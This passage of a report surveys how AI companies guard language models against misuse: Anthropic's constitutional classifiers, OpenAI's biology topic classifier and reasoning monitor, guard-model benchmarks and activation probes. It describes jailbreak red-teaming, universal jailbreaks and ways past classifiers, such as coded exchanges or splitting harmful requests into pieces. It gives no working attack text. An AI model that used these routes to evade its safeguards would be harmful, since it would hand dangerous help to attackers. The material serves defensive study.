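The main argument against relying on training alone is that the same model reads the manipulative text, decides whether to comply and writes the answer, so a user who manipulates it into complying gets the harmful answer. Better training makes this less frequent, and the progress from o3 to Astra suggests that the reduction can be large, but it provides no way to catch the remaining cases.

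DeepSeek's results suggest that even a closely related model can catch most unsafe responses. V3 gave unsafe responses to 36.4% of the jailbreak prompts when it answered them itself. Yet the risk control system, with V3 as its judge, reduced R1's unsafe responses to the same kind of prompts by about 95%. Judging a finished answer against written standards seems considerably easier than resisting manipulation while writing one. The standards also include an explicit warning to look for signs of manipulation, and the keyword list may have helped by picking up words common in jailbreaks.

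A well-trained model might reasonably be enough for a product where one bad answer does little damage. Relying on training alone is risky when a single detailed answer could contribute to a serious attack and the attacker can try hundreds of times. OpenAI describes its jailbreak tests of Astra as measuring only one layer of defense, and it keeps classifiers around the model in production.

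## Classifiers trained from written rules (2025)

DeepSeek's filter gives a general-purpose model a list of written standards for each judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published early that year, instead uses written rules to generate training data for two language models that only classify text.

Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which effectively remove a model's safeguards for a whole field. They reasoned that a person without scientific training who wanted to make a chemical or biological weapon would need detailed help with most steps of a long process, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A trick that works on only one question is of little use to such a person. Refusal training had not solved the problem. When the team fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably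 carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

### From rules to training data

The process starts with a constitution, here a list of the content to block and the content to allow. The published example concerns chemical weapons. Its harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly restricted chemicals, and evading the controls on their sale. The harmless list is much longer and includes common medicines, school chemistry and cooking. It also includes phishing scams, computer viruses and fake IDs. These are harmful, but the team trained the classifier to let them through because it is meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

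Next, a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude without refusal training, writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The ordinary version would refuse to write many of these examples. Another model removes any remaining refusals.

The team then varies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them, changing the system prompt and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The meaning and the label stay the same, so the classifier learns to recognise the content in many forms. Finally, the team adds a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text from contractors.

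The rules describing harmless content helped the classifiers catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Including examples generated from these rules improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry more reliably can use a stricter threshold, and so catch more attacks, without raising more false alarms.

### Stopping an answer partway through

The input classifier works much like Llama Guard, predicting a verdict as the next token. It also blocks attempts to set up a code between the user and the model, because the output classifier sees only the answer and might not be able to read one written in code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) later revised this design with classifiers that read both the prompt and the answer.

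Users see an answer as the model writes it, so Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier to produce a score after every token. The score sₜ estimates, from the first t tokens, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer. For example, if the threshold were 0.5 and the scores at four successive points were 0.02, 0.08, 0.31 and 0.74, the system would stop the answer at the fourth.

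Each training example has a single label y, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training compares that label with a prediction pₜ at every one of the T positions, by minimising

L = λ · L_NTP + Σₜ L_BCE(y, pₜ).

L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The team also keeps L_NTP, the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions, with weight λ to limit overfitting. Because the sum covers every position, training pushes the classifier to recognise a harmful answer as early as possible.

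The system can't take back a decision to stop. If the score jumps above the threshold for one word of a harmless answer, the user loses the rest, even if the score would have fallen again. One remedy is to use the highest score so far as the prediction, so that a single jump is penalised at every later position. That makes training unstable, however, because each correction reaches only the highest-scoring position. Sharma and colleagues begin with the current score and move gradually to the running maximum:

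pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

An output classifier that predicted a verdict token, as the input classifier does, was more accurate than one that scored each token. The team chose to score each token anyway because it made streaming simpler.

A classifier could still recognise a harmful answer too late. Sharma and colleagues measured this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, cutting off each blocked answer where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), the visible part was already harmful. During one test, a fault in the software around the classifier let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while one tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.

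### Results from testers and automated attacks

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay people to find faults), and about 183 were active. The testers tried to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000. For most of the programme, they could also resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed.

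In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. The most successful tester, across all of their reports, obtained answers to six questions with detail similar to the unrestricted model's.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and it also makes attacks much easier to block.

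An unrestricted model gave a sufficiently harmful answer to about 16% of a sample of the testers' prompts. This figure was low because the testers had often changed the meaning of the question to get past the safeguards. Refusal training reduced it to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the protection against these deliberate attacks therefore came from the classifiers.

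The team then built a more practical version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, including some designed to evade classifiers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the paper, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The starting rate is much higher than 14% partly because the team had discarded prompts that failed even on an unrestricted model.

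On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The difference was not statistically significant, but if it is accurate, 10 million conversations would produce about 38,000 extra refusals. The classifiers also increased estimated compute by 23.7%. Most of the increase comes from processing the input, which averaged about 19,300 tokens, compared with about 600 for the answer.

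The classifiers blocked harmless questions about chemistry more often than other harmless questions. Claude on its own refused 3.6% of a sample of harmless chemistry questions from users, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier general test. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the small ones weren't good enough at advanced chemistry.

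From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system guarded by chemical-weapons classifiers. In total, 339 participants got the system to answer at least one of the challenge's eight questions, and they spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their four methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

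The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether their answers were good enough, which a weapon maker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in production it could have repaired them. Even so, the result shows that a universal jailbreak is possible, though the classifiers made it laborious. The four winners needed about 50 hours each on average.

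### How useful is a jailbroken answer?

In the public challenge, even the answers that passed generally contained less detail than an unrestricted model's. Averaged over the eight questions, passing answers from all participants scored 4.8 points on Anthropic's grading scheme, compared with 7.0 for the unrestricted model. The 4.8 average probably understates what the jailbreaks could extract, because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

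Missing details matter more in a long process. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that a person completes a step with probability 0.95 after a fully detailed answer and 0.5 after a half-detailed one. From their best tester's results, they assume that an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise. The average chance of completing a step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

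For 50 steps, the chance of completing them all falls from 0.95⁵⁰, about 7.7%, to 0.77⁵⁰, about one in 470,000. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the person gets one try at each. Someone who noticed a failure could ask again, so the real reduction would be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Anthropic also ran a trial in which 24 people with a science or technical background but no biology experience had to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unrestricted model, and the third had a safeguarded model with an expert's jailbreak built into a tool. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day, while the unrestricted-model group did significantly better than both. This supports the idea that jailbreaks can make a model much less useful, but the trial tested only one jailbreak, and with eight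 people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic put the method into production with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable. The policy requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protection for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, CBRN weapons. For deployment, ASL-3 requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

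Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to act as though a model has crossed the threshold unless tests show that the model is far enough below it. The tests of Opus 4 didn't show this, so Anthropic had to treat the model as past the threshold without having determined that it was. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at the previous level, ASL-2, which relies on refusal training and more general misuse detection.

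A company can rewrite a policy it imposes on itself. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The May 2025 policy described a higher capability threshold for weapons but left the matching safeguards for a future update. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment. The criticism weakens the sense in which the policy "required" the classifiers, though it doesn't affect how well they work.

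Anthropic's safeguards report describes several layers around Opus 4, each meant to deal with a different problem.

| Layer | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Live classifiers | Blocking dangerous requests and answers during a conversation |
| Offline detection | Finding jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed |
| Vetted exemptions | Letting approved users do legitimate work that the classifiers would block |
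| Bug bounty | Learning of universal jailbreaks from skilled testers before others use them |
| Threat intelligence | Finding jailbreaks and stolen access credentials on public forums and black markets |
| Rapid response | Retraining the classifiers to block a newly discovered jailbreak |

The exemptions reduce false positives but create a new risk, because an attacker could steal an approved user's credentials. Anthropic therefore monitored these users and had outside firms look for leaked credentials. It later developed separate versions of its models for vetted users.

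The bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000. A jailbreak that took 50 hours and earned the maximum would pay $520 an hour. The current terms, in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, offer up to $35,000. Whether that is enough depends on what a black-market buyer would pay, which the threat-intelligence work was partly meant to determine.

For rapid response, Anthropic has a language model write many variations on a reported jailbreak and trains the classifier on them. It tried this on about 16,000 prompts from the prototype's testers, training on the earlier half and testing on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour, although putting a new classifier into production could take days. False positives on difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so each update may make the product somewhat worse for biologists. The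 later attacks came from the same testing programme as the earlier ones, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that the method helps less against unfamiliar attacks.

The public challenge is only indirect evidence about Opus 4's protection, because the production classifiers were smaller, aimed for fewer false positives and covered biology instead of chemistry. In automated tests before release, the production classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts on 25 biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from the prototype's testing, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. That comparison favours the production classifiers, since the testers had been trying to beat the prototype.

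Even with all these layers, Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available for up to one day in every five to ten. Over a two-month project, that would be as many as 6 to 12 days. The company argued that the jailbreak would probably degrade the answers and that a weapon maker would need help throughout the project, though the second argument fails if one good plan is all the weapon maker needs.

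### The harms left to other layers

The policy's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but when the classifiers went live they dealt only with biological ones. Anthropic said the new measures were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to keep users from getting single facts that are already easy to find.

The policy set no fixed threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic listed them as a capability that needed further assessment and might later require stronger safeguards. Fraud, incitement to violence and misinformation came under its general usage policy, so for these the company relied on refusal training and its ordinary misuse detection. This is a significant gap because refusal training did little against determined attackers in the company's own tests, and because fraud is far more common than attempts to build a biological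 weapon.

There are still good reasons to start with a narrow filter. A successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people, which justifies drawbacks that would be hard to defend in a spam filter. Each added topic would also expose more legitimate users to false positives. Anthropic adds that few people have a reason to attack a filter that blocks so little. If the filter also blocked popular material, many more people would have a reason to look for jailbreaks, and some of their methods might also get weapons questions past it.

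When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025, CyberScoop quoted the company as saying that false positives had halved since Opus 4 and fallen tenfold since it first described them. Without the underlying rates, it is hard to tell how many people were still affected. Anthropic (2026) concluded in a February review that it had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and noted that some other companies had added similar classifiers for biological weapons.

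The method isn't limited to weapons. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors? (2026)* uses written rules to generate up to 60,000 training dialogues on cybersecurity and chemical harm. Its invented users could plausibly have good or bad intentions, so a classifier can't simply learn to distrust a certain type of person. *HaloGuard 1.0 (2026)*, a classifier with public weights, applies the approach to many kinds of harm, and its rules specify legitimate uses such as journalism and support for victims.

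Writing good rules is probably harder for these everyday harms. Rules for a chemical-weapons classifier can be based on an official list of restricted substances, but harassment has no such list, and the same words can be a threat, a joke between friends or a victim's account of what happened. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation (2026)*, the rules for harassment alone run to more than 300 lines.

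## A topic classifier followed by a reasoning monitor (from mid-2025)

OpenAI introduced its main filter for biological risk in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and use other tools. A small classifier first picks out the messages about biology, because running a reasoning model on every message would be slow and expensive. A reasoning model then compares the agent's answers with a written policy and blocks those that break it. Staff can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas changing a rule in Anthropic's classifiers requires generating new examples and training them again.

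OpenAI added the filter as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but its previous models had already come close to that threshold and the agent was somewhat more capable. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution when it launched Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

### How the two tiers work

The first tier is a fast classifier that labels text as biology or not biology. Text labeled as biology goes to the second tier, a reasoning monitor. The monitor identifies which category of OpenAI's biological threat policy the answer falls into, if any, which determines whether the user may see it. The system checks all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

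| Category | What it covers | Ordinary users | Approved researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Help that has hardly any legitimate use | Block | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Detailed help with designing, altering, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine | Block | Show |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not let anyone start laboratory work | Show | Show |

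The last column describes an access programme that OpenAI was still building when it launched the agent. With several categories, OpenAI can relax one rule for a vaccine researcher and keep the rest. By contrast, Anthropic's live classifiers did not restrict model output for its vetted users at all.

In August 2025 OpenAI applied the same two tiers to GPT-5 Thinking and its smaller version. These were the first models with this level of biological risk that it offered through its API. OpenAI also screens traffic from business customers whose contracts stop it from storing their data, but it doesn't keep the text.

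### Recall and precision of each tier

| Tier | What it has to separate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology from everything else | 96.0% | 73.7% | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponisation and high-risk dual use from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% | 0.730 |

The two rows come from different tests. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on text resembling its ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels, and chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of the biology. It tested the monitor on deliberately difficult examples, which biology experts labelled by hand. Some were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were borderline between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The monitor would presumably do better on typical biology questions.

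A false positive in the first tier does little harm. About 26% of what the topic classifier passes on isn't about biology, but the user loses nothing unless the monitor makes a mistake too. The main cost is extra computation, which is easy to estimate. If b is the share of traffic that is about biology, the share that reaches the monitor is

b × recall / precision = b × 0.960 / 0.737 ≈ 1.3b.

If 2% of messages were about biology, the monitor would read about 2.6% of all messages, and OpenAI would save the cost of running it on the rest. Anthropic adopted its own two-stage screening in January 2026.

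A miss in the first tier is more serious because the text never reaches the monitor. Multiplying the two recall figures (0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80) gives a rough estimate that the tiers together might catch 80% of difficult harmful content. The topic classifier may be worse at recognising disguised biology, which would lower the figure. But the system checks a conversation at several points, so it may catch an answer after missing the request.

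The model's own training adds protection beyond the filter. Without the filter, the agent responded safely to 87.9% of challenging prompts written by testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, and to 96.9% of risky prompts resembling real traffic. If the model and the filter failed independently, about 12.1% × 20%, or 2.4%, of the testers' prompts would get unsafe answers. The true rate could be higher, since a prompt that gets past the model's training may also get past the monitor.

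For GPT-5, OpenAI republished the agent's figures instead of retesting the tiers, on the grounds that the monitoring models were the same. But the monitored model had changed. GPT-5 Thinking's safe completions give general information where an older model would have refused, so the monitor probably had more borderline answers to judge.

### What testers found

Tests by outside specialists partly made up for this. Nineteen testers with PhDs in biology spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 Thinking through the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports contained specific information useful for making a weapon, and found that the monitor would have blocked all three.

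In a larger campaign run by the security firm Gray Swan, 277 of 28,367 attempts produced high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that its monitor would have blocked 58, and it attributed the other two to grading errors. This is much better than the monitor's published recall of 83.8%, probably because the monitor's test set includes so many of its past failures. But the reviewed examples were selected because they got a harmful answer out of the model, so an attacker who studied the monitor might evade it more often.

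OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute the monitor's policy and reasoning traces. Over four rounds of testing, the institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on the agent and got past some layers but never all of them. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that relying so heavily on monitoring during reasoning and tool use could create a single point of failure. In 80 hours on GPT-5, FAR.AI found one potential way past the whole monitoring system, though using it made the answers substantially worse.

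These tests mainly covered harmful answers that got through, and there is less evidence about useful answers that the system blocked. In one exercise, 16 biosafety specialists submitted 179 reports on the agent, 25 of which were about needless refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepted lower precision in return for higher recall, and that the filter will sometimes block safe uses.

The filter can also miss information that a user collects in small, harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI considers this risk low, citing an experiment in which people without biosafety training took quizzes on making two biological weapons. On one quiz, they averaged 44.7% with ordinary search tools alone and 50.5% with ChatGPT agent. On the other, they averaged 37.8% with search tools alone and 36.9% with the agent. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the agent could still have helped moderately.

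### Supplying the policy at run time

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) describes Safety Reasoner, the company's tool behind the second tier. It also announces two open-weight models that use the same approach, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

A developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy and a piece of text. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, and a shopping site could write one on fake reviews. The model reasons about how the policy applies to the text, then gives its verdict. Llama Guard also took its categories from the prompt, but it gave a verdict without reasoning first.

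OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by giving a model policies and content to label, and rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. The policy isn't fixed in the model's weights, so staff can change it faster than they could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a product with a strict policy, then adjusts the policy after learning more about how people use the product.

| | Rules learned in training | Policy supplied at run time |
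|---|---|---|
| Changing a rule | Collect or generate examples, then retrain | Edit the policy |
| Speed and cost | Usually fast and cheap | Slow and expensive, because the model writes out its reasoning |
| Accuracy | Can be better on complex risks, given tens of thousands of good examples | Useful for new or subtle risks with few examples |
| Explanation | Usually a score or a label | A reasoning trace, which may contain errors |

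Safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches, which adds about 19% to the computing power used for everything else. Classifiers with fixed rules don't always use less. Anthropic estimated that its more practical classifiers from early 2025 added 23.7%, partly because they read all the traffic. The two figures come from different products, but they suggest that a slow monitor behind a good first filter can use about as much computing power as a faster classifier that reads everything. OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and steps in if it finds unsafe content.

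OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with GPT-5 Thinking and with the general-purpose gpt-oss models they are based on. For the first column, the models received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under every one. The other two columns give F1 scores, as percentages, on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and on ToxicChat.

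| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The low scores in the first column partly reflect the strict marking. If errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time. The comparison with the original gpt-oss models is more informative. Training on policy labelling raised the larger model's score by nearly 14 percentage points and put both open models slightly ahead of GPT-5 Thinking. The differences on the two older tests are much smaller, so the training seems to have helped most with applying unfamiliar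 or complicated policies.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but it gives no figures. It also warns that the reasoning traces can contain invented material, including statements that don't match the policy. A moderator can use a trace to find a badly worded rule, but the trace isn't reliable evidence of why the model reached its verdict.

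In a test where user messages tried to make the model disobey its standing instructions, the 20b safeguard model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the original gpt-oss-20b. This weakness may matter more than the previous one, because a guard model constantly reads text written by users, and some of them will try to influence its verdict. OpenAI considers it less important for a model that users don't talk to directly. The test took place in a chat setting, so it doesn't show how often such attempts would succeed when the model is classifying text.

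### Do specialised guard models do better than general ones?

OpenAI's results suggest that specialised training helps, but *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, seems to show the opposite. It presents BELLS, a benchmark for systems that detect misuse. The researchers tested filters including LLM Guard, Meta's Prompt Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo in January and February 2025. They compared these with general models such as Claude 3.5 and Grok 2, which they simply told to "classify the following prompt as harmful or benign".

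The dataset has 990 plain prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions of them rewritten as jailbreaks. It covers 11 kinds of harm, from harassment to weapons. With D for the share of harmful prompts that a system detects and F for its false-positive rate on plain harmless prompts, the BELLS score amounts to

0.25 × D(jailbreaks) + 0.25 × D(plain prompts) + 0.5 × (1 − F).

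Under this formula, a filter that flags everything and a filter that flags nothing both score 0.5, so a system has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones to do well.

The general models scored higher than the specialised systems. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plain harmful requests in some categories, including weapons and hacking. Some systems had apparently learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak instead of the harm. They flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came in a jailbreak template, but let through a direct question about making a bomb.

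The comparison is somewhat unfair to Prompt Guard, which is designed to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. The researchers reply that a filter in a real product has to handle every kind of misuse. They also tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta designed for harmful content, but only on plain prompts. It did worse than the general models. They could not test the private monitors of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

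The results from BELLS and OpenAI's safeguard models suggest that a guard model needs to be built on a strong general model, and that training it to apply policies can then improve it further. BELLS is therefore not evidence against specialised training. Its best specialised system, NeMo, was itself a general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a more elaborate prompt, and OpenAI's safeguard models also began as capable general models.

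BELLS also asked models whether a prompt was harmful, and separately gave them the prompt to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response conflicted with its verdict on about 30% of prompts, and Grok-2 and Mistral Large were inconsistent on more than half. The models often answered requests that they had correctly labelled harmful. A separate check can therefore help even when the same model judges the prompt and answers it, as DeepSeek found with V3.

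Having a model check every request it receives roughly doubles the computation. The researchers consider this worthwhile for critical uses, but a company with a very large product may not. They also tried a vote among three models, which raised the detection rate from 90% for the best single model to 94%. That test had only 100 prompts, so the improvement was a few cases at most.

### Reasoning without writing it down

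A reasoning monitor uses much of its compute to generate its trace. GuardReasoner, an open guard model from 2025, writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained GuardReasoner to do this reasoning in its internal states.

A language model normally turns its internal state into a token, which becomes part of the input for the next step. REALGUARD instead feeds the internal state directly back in as the next input. After each step k, it computes the probability pₖ that it has reasoned enough. It stops and gives its verdict once pₖ exceeds a threshold τ or it reaches a fixed maximum number of steps.

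The model learns this gradually. GuardReasoner answers three questions, with written reasoning for each: whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused, and whether the response is harmful. Liu and colleagues replaced the written reasoning for one question at a time, so the model could still learn from the remaining text at each stage. The training data contained 127,544 examples.

They tested the result on nine public benchmarks, including ToxicChat, HarmBench and XSTest. The F1 scores below are averages across the three questions, and the times are for a verdict without an explanation.

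| Guard model | Method | Mean F1 (%) | Time per verdict (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | Written reasoning, then a verdict | 83.95 | 792 |
| REALGUARD-8B | Internal reasoning, then a verdict | 84.91 | 57 |
| ThinkGuard-8B | Verdict, then an optional explanation | 78.55 | 38 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Verdict only | 84.52 | 54 |

REALGUARD-8B was about 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner-8B and averaged only 1.6 internal steps. The gain in accuracy is small, and some of it may come from the additional training. Qwen3Guard, which doesn't reason, came within half a point of REALGUARD under the more lenient of two interpretations of its labels, and it ran at almost the same speed. On these benchmarks, good training seems to matter at least as much as explicit reasoning.

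Nobody can read internal reasoning, so Liu and colleagues trained a second, smaller model to write an explanation on request. It uses the conversation and REALGUARD's internal states, and takes about a quarter of a second more. A language model judged up to 87.73% of these explanations acceptable, but an acceptable explanation may not be the true one, because the second model could work out a plausible reason from the conversation alone.

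REALGUARD suits deployments with fixed rules and heavy traffic. It learned what counts as harmful from labelled examples, so a company that changed its policy would probably have to retrain it.

### OpenAI's safeguards up to GPT-6.2

OpenAI still blocks biological content outside the model, and in 2026 it extended its other real-time safeguards. With GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers, which read the answering model's internal states to detect cyber abuse. OpenAI may have wanted another method besides the two-tier system partly because a topic classifier saves money only when the topic is rare, and much ordinary programming resembles security work. If 30% of traffic counted as relevant, a topic classifier as accurate as the one for biology would send 39% of all traffic to the reasoning monitor.

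OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6, and planned to keep searching during deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it made the safeguards better at considering several conversations together, which addresses the problem of users collecting harmful information in pieces. It strengthened the model's own refusals too. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

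OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks during development and that it had adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. The company also strengthened its protections against distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on another model's answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, still lists blocking safeguards among its main protections, alongside alignment, sandboxing and monitoring.

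SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, shows what the biology classifiers contributed by comparing versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. One benchmark consisted of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The system blocked every request with the full production safeguards on, but an early version of the model with the biology classifiers off refused only 2.1%. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. The early version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and went on helping, although the same help could apply to a dangerous sequence.

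SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem, because the classifiers blocked everything. SecureBio switched the classifiers on and off as a group, so its results don't show whether the topic classifier and the reasoning monitor still work together as they did in 2025. The model's own refusals still matter because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can turn the classifiers off for approved users.

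## Cheap screening first, costly checks second (January 2026)

OpenAI's topic classifier still sends every harmless biology question to the slow reasoning monitor, and Anthropic's 2025 classifiers run on all traffic. In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which adds a first stage that uses little compute and looks for signs of harm instead of a topic. Ideally, a student's question about cell division never reaches the second check, which uses more compute.

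Anthropic still trains the classifiers from written rules, but the paper changes the rest of the 2025 design in three steps. First, one classifier reads the request and the answer together. Second, a classifier that uses less compute runs before it. Third, an activation probe replaces that earlier classifier.

### Reading the request and the answer together

Further testing showed that the 2025 design, which judged requests and answers separately, missed harm that is visible only when the two are read together. Attacks that exploited this gap also made the model's answers worse, though by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, but scored 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The variation worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find methods that degrade answers less.

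An exchange classifier closes much of this gap. It first reads the request alone, as an input classifier would. Once the model starts to answer, the classifier checks the new tokens in batches, each time with the whole conversation available. The software stores the results of its computation on earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess a long request for every batch.

The team didn't need a new training method for this. Its existing input classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well when it was also given the answer. But the older design had used an even smaller model to read answers, so the exchange classifier increased the computing power needed for the safeguards by 50%. Anthropic estimated in early 2025 that the older safeguards added about 24% to the computing power needed to run the model. If so, the new design would add about 36%.

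### What the cascade saves

The second change was to run the expensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges. A first-stage classifier, about one-third as expensive as the second, reads everything and passes on about 10%. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or about 77%.

A false alarm in the first stage leads only to a closer check, as with OpenAI's topic classifier. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

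By the same calculation, halving the first stage's compute would save more than halving the share of traffic passed on. Cutting that share from 10% to 5% would lower the total from 0.43 to 0.38, while halving the first stage's compute would lower it to 0.27. A first stage that used no compute would leave a total of 0.10.

In practice, compute use fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. Updating the second stage to Claude Haiku 4.5 and more efficient software cut it about threefold. The cascade accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the rounded figures above would give.

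### How an activation probe works

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The model has to compute these anyway, and they are normally discarded. An activation probe uses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, the simplest kind. At token t it computes a score zₜ and a probability pₜ:

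zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ)).

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from all the layers, joined end to end. W holds one learned weight for each number in the list, and b is a learned constant. The function σ turns the score into a probability of harm. A score of 0 means 50%, and a positive score means harm is more likely than not.

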